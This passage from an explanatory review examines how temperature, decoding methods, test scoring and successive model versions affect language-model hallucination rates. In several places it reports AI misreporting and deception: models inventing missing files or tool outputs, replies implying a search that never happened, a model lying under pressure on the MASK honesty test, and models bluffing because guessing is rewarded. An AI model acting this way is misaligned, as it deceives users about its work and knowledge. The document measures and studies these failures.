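| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, as above | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

The method made nearly as few errors as greedy decoding, with much less repetition. It also made fewer errors than lowering p for the whole text at the same level of diversity. Still, more than 40% of the named entities were errors by this measure. Further training on Wikipedia text reduced errors more than removing the randomness did. With the same decoding, it lowered the error rate to 23.6% when each sentence included its article's title and the training concentrated on the second half of sentences.

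Later tests of factual-nucleus sampling gave mixed results. Li and colleagues tried it on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a Meta model from 2023, in five subject areas. In science, 41% of responses with factual-nucleus sampling contained a hallucination, compared with about 49% for both greedy decoding and top-p. In finance, 71% did, compared with 69% for greedy decoding and 63% for top-p. They also noted that methods like this are sensitive to settings such as the rate of decay.

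Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) object in *REAL Sampling* that a word's position in the sentence is only a rough guide to the risk of error. A model may spread its probability over many words because it does not know who wrote a film, or because a new sentence could start in many acceptable ways. The two distributions can look alike, but only the uncertainty about the film calls for a lower cut-off.

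Chang and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one family to separate uncertainty caused by ignorance from uncertainty caused by having many acceptable continuations. If larger models are more certain at some point in a text, the smaller model's uncertainty there probably reflects ignorance, and if size makes no difference, many continuations are probably acceptable. They trained a small model to predict which cause applies and used it to set the cut-off for each token. In automatic tests, the method produced fewer errors than top-p at the same level of diversity. Human judges found less of a difference, rating the method's text more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, with the rest tied.

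Other methods keep the random sampling and then select from the results. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes drawing five sentences with top-p and keeping the one whose words recur most in the other four. This should remove details that come up by chance, but it would keep an error that the model repeats across samples. DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers, has a similar limit. It cannot correct misinformation the model learned in training, according to the survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024).

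### The same temperature in different models

Sampling divides the logits by the temperature, so the effect of a given temperature depends on how far apart the logits are. Suppose one model gives its three candidate answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, and another gives them 95%, 4% and 1%. The second model still gives its leading answer 86% of the time at T = 1.5, which is more often than the first does even at T = 0.5 (78%). If a new version's logits were all exactly twice the old version's, the new version would need T = 2 to behave as the old one did at T = 1.

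Chang and colleagues found that larger models in the Pythia family, a set of open models trained on the same data, were on average more certain of the next token in Wikipedia text. A test that uses the same temperature for every model size will therefore usually give the larger model less randomness. That may be fair, since greater certainty is part of what makes the larger model different, but using the same temperature does not isolate the effect of randomness.

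Default temperatures can also differ between models. According to Renze and Guven, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 interface accepted temperatures from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.7, while its GPT-4 interface accepted 0 to 2 with a default of 1. Anyone who compared the two models at their defaults therefore changed the temperature along with the version.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and the temperature applies to every token in it. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the chains that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows only one chain, which may not end in the answer that sampling produces most often.

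At low temperatures, a reasoning model's chain of thought may never end. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it repeated the same passage at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models generally looped more often. Among models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, one with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. In another family, a small model looped in 30% of its responses, and the larger model that had supplied its training examples looped in 4%.

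Pipis and colleagues trace much of this to steps that a model has not learned well. Suppose that 70% of the training examples take the correct next step and 30% return to the start. A model that cannot tell the correct step from four others will divide the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

A higher temperature lets the model escape a loop, but the correct step still has a low probability, and the chain takes longer than it should. In the experiments, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the smaller models still wrote longer chains than the larger ones. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. The usual advice to set a low temperature for factual accuracy can make these models loop, and most providers of open reasoning models recommend a setting high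 enough to prevent this.

Randomness is also useful when the software runs several chains and takes the most common answer. For example, a model might have three possible chains that lead to the correct answer, each with a probability of 20%, and one that leads to a wrong answer, with a probability of 30%. The correct answer has 60% in total and will usually win the vote. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole chain to a power and rescales the results. With a power of four, the wrong answer gets 63%, because it has the most probable single chain.

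Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The same exponent changed the probabilities slightly on some problems and drastically on others. Unlike power sampling, a low temperature sharpens one token at a time, but both can concentrate the output on a single wrong line of reasoning.

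## What experiments on temperature have found

Capable models make errors at about the same rate at any temperature between 0 and 1. Temperature affects small models more, and at high enough temperatures text can stop making sense altogether. Many of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but a few from 2026 include newer ones.

### Multiple-choice questions, T from 0 to 1

Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, the same 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, medicine, law and mathematics. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an answer, and each answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures. Most did slightly worse as the temperature rose, but none of the changes were statistically significant. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam, where the p-value was 0.40, meaning that if temperature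 had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 40% of the time.

The statistical test they used was not very sensitive, though. Models answered the same questions at every temperature and tended to get each one either always right or always wrong, but the Kruskal-Wallis test treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from a different set of questions. It therefore counted the large gaps between easy and hard questions as noise, which could hide a small decline. The p-values also suggest this problem. They would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if temperature had no effect and the test suited the data, but seven of the nine were above 0.95. A test that compared each question with itself at other temperatures would have had a better chance of detecting the slight decline. The results make a large effect unlikely for these models, but an effect of a point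 or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

Llama 2 7B had the lowest p-value, 0.07, but it did no better than guessing. It put 39% of its answers in the wrong format, so its scores are weak evidence of how temperature affects accuracy.

### Long answers, T from 0 to 1

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tested temperature on written answers, which give a model more ways to go wrong than a multiple-choice exam does. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters wrote answers of up to 256 tokens to about 860 biomedical questions. GPT-4o split the answers into single statements, and another model with access to online sources judged whether each was true. All four models did best at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, and the share of true statements fell slightly towards T = 1. Seo and colleagues nevertheless report no consistent trend, presumably because the decline was small compared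 with the fluctuations in each model's scores. They suggest 0.2 to 0.3 as a compromise.

Seo and colleagues' scoring may overstate how well the models did at low temperatures. They tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and tend to repeat themselves when there is little randomness. They deleted repeated sentences before scoring, so an answer that made one true statement and then kept repeating it would have received full marks. The score is also a rough measure of a slight decline, since its correlation with human scores was only 0.55 on 99 answers that people also checked.

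Two newer and more capable models showed almost no change. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7-thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without web search. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, the graders looked for packages and functions that do not exist. These are the hallucination rates:

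| Subject | GLM, T = 0 | GLM, T = 0.6 | GLM, T = 1 | Opus, T = 0 | Opus, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research papers | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medical guidelines | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Programming | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The averages differ by less than half a point and move in opposite directions for the two models. Individual subjects vary more but show no pattern. For example, GLM's rate in law falls by 3 points and then rises by 5. Swings like these are probably chance, so the test could miss a small effect, though not one as large as that of web search, which cut the rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to about 30%.

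At T = 0, with no randomness in sampling, most of the claims still lacked proper support, so chance can explain few of these errors. They resemble the example of Turkey's capital, where the model assigns the highest probability to the false answer.

### Tasks with a supplied text, T from 0 to 1

A supplied document should make a model's likeliest answer more probable and so reduce the effect of temperature. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored how closely answers based on a given text matched reference answers at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. For most models, the score changed by no more than 0.01 or 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older small model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Similarity is a rough measure of faithfulness, since an answer with one wrong figure can closely resemble the right one. *How Much Do LLMs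 Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a far larger test, found that a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in only 60% of cases.

*Grounded Optimization* (2026) even reports fewer errors at higher temperatures. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrote personal documents, and software counted the errors it could detect:

| T | Errors per document | Errors per document with all safeguards |
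|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

The published counts imply only 25 documents at each temperature. Some documents had many more errors than others, so each average in the middle column has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8. That is about as large as the apparent improvement, and the paper describes the trend cautiously. It is less cautious in presenting the last column as a sign that models follow instructions less well at higher temperatures. The rise there from 0.12 to 0.24 means six errors instead of three, which is very little evidence for that claim.

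Raising the temperature can also make a text less factual without harming the task that uses it. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe molecules from their chemical notation at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. As the temperature rose, the model's descriptions agreed less with reference descriptions. The researchers then added the model's descriptions to yes-or-no questions about the molecules, such as whether a compound is toxic. Scores stayed within 3% of one another, with the best results at 0.1 and 0.5 and slight dips at 0.3 and 0.9.

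The second result could have been stable, unlike the first, for several reasons. The temperature applied only to the descriptions, because the software always chose the more probable of "yes" and "no". The descriptions were also already poor, so more randomness could not make them much worse. At T = 0.6, those from general-purpose models had a consistency score of only 7% to 14%. The reference descriptions came from another model, MolT5, so this score measures agreement with MolT5 and only indirectly measures truth. Better information did help, as facts from a chemical database raised the model's score from 42% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%.

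### Where errors rise steeply

Renze and Guven tested only one model, GPT-3.5, at temperatures above 1. Its accuracy on the 100 questions began to drop just above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6. Random guessing on a multiple-choice exam would score well above zero, so at that temperature the model was no longer giving usable answers. Incoherent text is a different problem from hallucination, in which a model makes false claims that sound plausible.

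Seo and colleagues relied on this one curve, citing Renze and Guven, when they chose not to test temperatures above 1 because they considered it known that these make hallucination worse. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from a different task. It measured hallucinations in conversations where the models had background text to draw on. The rate stayed low and stable at the lower temperatures and then rose suddenly, both for single replies and for whole conversations.

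The formula for temperature explains why the curve can be flat and then steep. This table returns to the earlier example of one right token and 10,000 unsuitable ones, and shows how often a model picks the right token if its probability at T = 1 is 99% or 90%:

| Probability of the right token at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.4 | T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 66% | 36% |
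| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 57% | 26% | 11% |

The less confident model reaches the steep part of the curve at a lower temperature. Adding top-p sampling can allow a higher temperature before the text becomes incoherent.

Experiments with smaller models are consistent with this. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy on factual questions fell in every model and dataset as temperature rose. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost less. However, the test included only questions that the model had already answered correctly, like the earlier example about Canada, and left out those like the one about Turkey, where a higher temperature helps. Accuracy was therefore almost certain to fall, and the result is weak evidence of the net effect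 on a normal set of questions. The comparison between models is more useful, since each model started from questions it could answer.

Ivgi and colleagues found that when Pythia-12B, an open base model, listed facts, higher temperatures led to fewer repetitions and more hallucinations. They gave the model 95 prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", generated five lists for each prompt at each temperature, and sorted the items into correct facts, hallucinations and repetitions. They saw the same trend in other models and with top-p sampling.

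The prompts partly explain why higher temperatures produced more false items. The Olympic rings have only five colours, so a model that fills all 25 lines of a list of them must repeat colours or add false ones. At low temperatures it mostly repeats, which adds no false items to the count, while at high temperatures it makes up new items. But the number of correct facts also fell as temperature rose, which the extra lines cannot explain. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling randomly skips low-confidence facts. If the first token of a correct fact has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at T = 1 misses it about half the time.

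### Why the results differ

Results on multiple-choice questions may stay flat as temperature changes because the exam counts only the final choice. A model can make a false statement in its reasoning and still choose the right letter, so a rise in false statements could go unnoticed. Seo and colleagues, by contrast, checked every statement. A one-letter answer also leaves no room for one error to lead to another, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Renze and Guven's main test wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-3.5 was equally stable with that prompt and with one that asked only for the letter.

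The effect of temperature also depends on how confident the model is, especially in long answers. In the earlier example of a biography with 20 decisive tokens, a 95% chance of choosing each one correctly at T = 1 made the whole text right only 36% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it would be right 98% of the time, so greedy decoding could improve it very little. This may be why T = 1 did little harm to Claude Opus 4.5 and much more to Falcon-7B, though a strong model can be just as confident about its false answers.

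How a study counts repeated facts also affects the comparison. Low temperatures make base models repeat themselves, and neither Ivgi and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues count a repeated fact as false. Both studies' measures of truthfulness therefore favor low temperatures, though a user who wanted 15 different facts might be dissatisfied with the same three repeated several times.

### Which models still let users set the temperature

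Many users can no longer act on these findings, because the companies that run the most capable models have restricted or removed the temperature setting. Anthropic warned developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both. It then removed both settings in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any value other than the default.

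| Model | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, if they leave top-p alone |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No, only the default value works |
| Claude Fable 5, through Amazon | No, it must be 1.0 or left out |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No, Anthropic tells developers to leave it out |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | No, according to Fan and colleagues |
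| GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Pro | Yes, but Google strongly recommends 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, they accept a value but ignore it |

The entry for Claude Fable 5 comes from *Claude Fable 5*, a page by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to the model. Anthropic adds that some values return an error for Fable 5.2. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 has no effect and produces no error.

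Google recommends keeping Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0, contrary to the usual advice to lower the temperature for factual work. In guidance that Fan and colleagues quote, Google says that the model's reasoning works best at the default and that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics. Pipis and colleagues observed the same kind of looping in open reasoning models.

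Users of these models cannot lower the temperature to reduce false answers, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that doing so would help little. They do lose repeatability. Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 mainly because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. Fable 5.2 instead offers five levels of effort, which control how deeply the model thinks before it answers. In the *HalluHard* tests, turning on reasoning reduced hallucinations, but more effort did not necessarily reduce them further.

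Fan and colleagues ranked models that they had run at different temperatures. They ran most models at T = 0, but they had to leave the GPT models at their default and followed Google's advice to run Gemini at 1.0. They defend this by citing the tiny differences they found when they tested temperature. That is reasonable, although they tested only two of the models, neither of them from OpenAI or Google.

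Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can still choose the temperature. For a small model, the evidence favours trying a low temperature first and checking the output for repetition as well as errors. For a reasoning model, the developer's recommended value is a safer starting point than zero. Values above 1 are harder to judge, because DeepSeek recommends 1.3 for conversation but GPT-3.5 was already getting worse in that range. A model with more widely spaced logits could run at 1.3 without getting worse. Testing it on the same questions at 1.0 and 1.3 would show whether its answers change for the worse.

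## How and why the rate changes between model versions

A new model version has new weights, which can change both the information stored in the model and how it selects words. The developer may also have made it answer "I don't know" more often, lengthened its answers, trained it to reason before answering or connected it to a search engine. A release usually combines several of these changes, so a single error rate cannot show which ones affected truthfulness.

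### Knowledge and willingness to answer

An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) comes close to separating a model's knowledge from its willingness to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once with no further instruction and once with an instruction never to abstain.

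| Instruction | Reply | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| None | False | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| None | No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Never abstain | Correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Never abstain | False | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Never abstain | No answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many false answers as o4-mini when it was free to decline, but almost as many when it was instructed to answer every question. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer, and little came from greater knowledge. Declining usually avoided a false answer, since the instruction produced about 62 extra answers per hundred questions, of which 6 were right and 56 wrong.

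### Length and search

Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances of an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's testing and safety, gives average reply lengths on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical replies. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters, the later GPT-5.6 Sol 3,228 and GPT-6 Astra 3,185. If GPT-5.5 and Sol were equally reliable per sentence, more of GPT-5.5's replies would contain an error. Sol's and Astra's replies were close in length, so length probably explains little of any difference between those two models, at least on medical questions.

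Search supplies facts that the weights lack. In the *HalluHard* tests, it roughly halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI points out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail to find the answer, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining then still rewards a guess. Search also makes a new kind of false statement possible, in which the model implies that it looked something up when it did not. OpenAI tests for this by giving models tasks that normally need search while the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

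### Why pretraining produces errors

In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI argues that a model will make false statements after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, even if all of that text is true. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns, and a sentence with the wrong date reads as well as one with the right date.

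The proof links writing true statements to sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them from true text and half of them random errors, and sort it by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

e ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here e is the share of the model's own output that is false, m is the share of the pile that this method sorts wrongly, and V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous replies. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

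Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If true text always gives a date, a model that cannot tell the right date from the others will reject them all, and so misclassify the valid half of the pile. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% minus δ. A well-calibrated model has a small δ, so it would state a wrong date almost every time. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" can avoid this because it has a large δ, which lowers the bound. This is why Kalai and colleagues expect a model that avoids hallucinations to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

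Facts that the training text mentions only once are nearly as hard to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, OpenAI expects a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The share of facts that appear only once is used to estimate how many the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. More training text should therefore help most with facts that many people write about. But it also adds new facts that appear only once, so a larger model can answer far more questions correctly than its predecessor and still be wrong about obscure people.

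A new model version can correct some errors without learning new facts. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out one letter at a time and reaches the right answer, 1.

### Why guessing pays

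Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. OpenAI argues that scoring by plain accuracy discourages this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, while a guess might be right. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, Model B gets a higher score than Model A, which never hallucinates because it admits when it is unsure, since Model B is the same except that it guesses in those cases.

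OpenAI examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. OpenAI concludes that a few extra tests for hallucination will not change much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

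Its proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to state the rule in the question. With this value as the penalty k in the score C − kI, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. If t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, and the 2026 article uses 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. If its chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

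Stating the rule matters because any fixed level of caution will be too low for some tests and too high for others. A model that is told the penalty for errors can answer freely when it is small and hold back when it is large, as students do in exams with negative marking.

Kalai and colleagues also show how plain accuracy can make an improvement look like a step backwards. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first one stood, and if not, the system abstained. The published scores imply these results, give or take a point for rounding:

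| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | False, without check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the false answers, but every model also lost some correct ones. All four models would therefore rank lower with the check than without it on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 1 for errors, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

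### Objections to the incentive argument

The experiment shows that guessing raises a score, but not that developers' pursuit of scores made their models guess. Testing that would require training the same model under each scoring rule and comparing the results. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to pursue higher scores. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA when free to abstain.

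A rival explanation is that models learn to bluff because many developers train them on the preferences of human raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The reward model, a program trained to predict the raters' choices, learns this preference and passes it on to the language model. If so, models would still learn to bluff even if every leaderboard changed its scoring.

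Moon (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which compares successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. It measures overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct choices. Overconfidence was 9 points higher after the preference-training stage than before it. However, the four training recipes have much in common, and comparing stages does not isolate which part of the training caused the increase.

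Moon's main experiment tests the proposed remedy. To follow a stated threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold, and these small models hardly did so. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention changed by less than one percentage point with the instruction and fell slightly without it. One model was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

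The models did no better when Moon gave them the probability instead of making them estimate it. He showed them one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still made almost no difference. He also trained one of the models to follow thresholds, but it did not do so consistently at values missing from its training.

All four larger models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty seems to work partly on the strongest models of 2025 and hardly at all on small ones. A small model may abstain often only because the prompt mentioned abstaining.

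Penalties for errors may not stop a model that is confident and wrong. A model that is 95% sure of a false answer should still give it when an error loses 9 points. The errors that Tan and colleagues found repeated in all 15 samples may be of this kind, and correcting them takes better knowledge or a better source. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model that is careful only when the question mentions a penalty would be of little help to these users.

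### OpenAI's models

Some early models scored worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones did. The still larger models that followed scored better, which fits OpenAI's claim that the later stages of training make models repeat fewer popular misconceptions.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that a model could get worse within three months under the same name. When they asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would score, while GPT-3.5 improved. They traced part of the fall to GPT-4 less often following requests to reason step by step. In the first version of their paper, they had tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite" would show the same drop without losing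 any ability, so testing only primes greatly exaggerated the change.

The best-known reversal came in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It tested them on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, alongside the earlier reasoning model o1. OpenAI does not state what it divided by, but its SimpleQA figures for o4-mini are close to those in later tests that used all questions. If that holds for every figure, the remainder is the share of questions without a definite answer:

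| Test | Model | Correct | False | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI gives different reasons for the two newer models. It expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, but added that it needed more research to understand the cause.

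The share of questions left unanswered supports this account of o3. For every hundred PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with a net gain of 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. o3 scores 12 points higher than o1 if there is no penalty, but lower, by 26 points to 31, if each wrong answer loses 1 point. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points. On SimpleQA the tradeoff was worse, with 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

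The GPT-5 series reversed this for the small models, as the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini shows. The evidence from SimpleQA is weaker for the full-sized models. GPT-5 gave false answers to about 44% of the questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues, and o3 to 51% in OpenAI's test, while both had an accuracy of 49%. But these were separate tests run months apart. Three published tests of o4-mini on the same benchmark found false shares ranging from 75% to 79%, so the 7-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 is not much larger than the variation between tests of a model with the same name.

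OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra differently, using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol reply in the same conversations, then counted how often their replies contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, with the largest gains at settings that allow very little reasoning.

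The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. OpenAI gave the 4.2% figure at launch and soon lowered it to 2%. The article does not name the test, so it is unclear whether these rates come from the flagged conversations.

OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The way it chose those conversations could also distort the comparison between the models. If an old model and a new one each made errors in 5% of conversations, independently of each other, a test built from the old model's errors would give the old model a rate near 100% and the new one a rate of 5%, although they are equally reliable. The test therefore favours Astra if many of the flagged errors were Sol's, but the comparison is more even if they came from still older models.

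Artificial Analysis did not build its AA-Omniscience test from Sol's mistakes, so the test does not have this problem. Astra was more accurate than Sol on it and gave far fewer false answers, so the improvement involved both more knowledge and less guessing.

### Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two ways a model can improve. The two products have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without search on four sets of factual questions: SimpleQA Verified (Google's variant of SimpleQA), AA-Omniscience, 100Q-Hard (an internal set) and ECLeKTic (which covers twelve languages). For each set, it reports the shares of correct, incorrect and uncertain replies, and the net score (correct minus incorrect).

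Claude Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, raised its net score mainly by abstaining when it was uncertain. Mythos 5 raised its own by answering more questions correctly. It scored well above Opus 4.8 on all four tests, but it also gave more false answers on three of them. Someone who wanted the fewest false answers would therefore usually choose Opus 4.8, despite its lower net score.

Compared with Claude Mythos Preview, a closer relative, Mythos 5 had a higher share of correct answers on three of the tests. On the tests where Opus 4.8 had the fewest errors, Mythos 5's share of false answers was about the same as Preview's. This looks like a gain in knowledge with little change in how often the model states something false.

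The same readiness to answer does harm when the model should ask for something instead. Anthropic wrote some prompts that refer to a missing item, such as a file the user never attached, and others that ask the model to use a tool it does not have, such as a database. A model failed if it invented the missing content or the tool's output.

| Model | Invented missing material | Invented a tool's output |
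|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18% | 13% |

Anthropic links these results to the factual ones and describes Mythos 5 as more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This tendency explains the first column better than the second, where Mythos 5 did slightly better than Preview. The choice of examples can also tilt a comparison between versions. Anthropic built the tool test from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, and warns that this lowers Opus 4.6's score relative to the other models.

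Mythos 5 was not more credulous on every test. In another test, Anthropic asked about things that do not exist, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once as if they existed ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the false premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second, ahead of Preview and the older Opus models. On MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, Mythos 5 lied more often than Preview and Opus 4.8 but less often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

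The next release, Fable 5.1, continued the trend towards answering more questions, but only about half of its extra answers on AA-Omniscience were right. The share of false replies then roughly halved with Fable 5.2. However, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 on version 1.1 of the test, so some of the fall may come from the new questions.

### Gemini models

When Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro had by far the highest accuracy, at 71%, but when it did not know an answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, which suggests that they usually decline when they cannot answer correctly.

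A difference in prompts, rather than Google teaching its models to abstain, could account for much of the contrast between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis tells models to answer only if they are confident, while the SimpleQA questions came with no such instruction. A single instruction cut GPT-5-mini's share of unanswered questions from 63% to under 2%. Testing both Gemini models on the same questions with the same prompt would show whether the models themselves differ in how often they abstain.

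### Do newer models make fewer false statements?

The table lists pairs of models that one organisation tested on the same questions. A plus sign means the newer model had the higher rate.

| Older and newer model | Test | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
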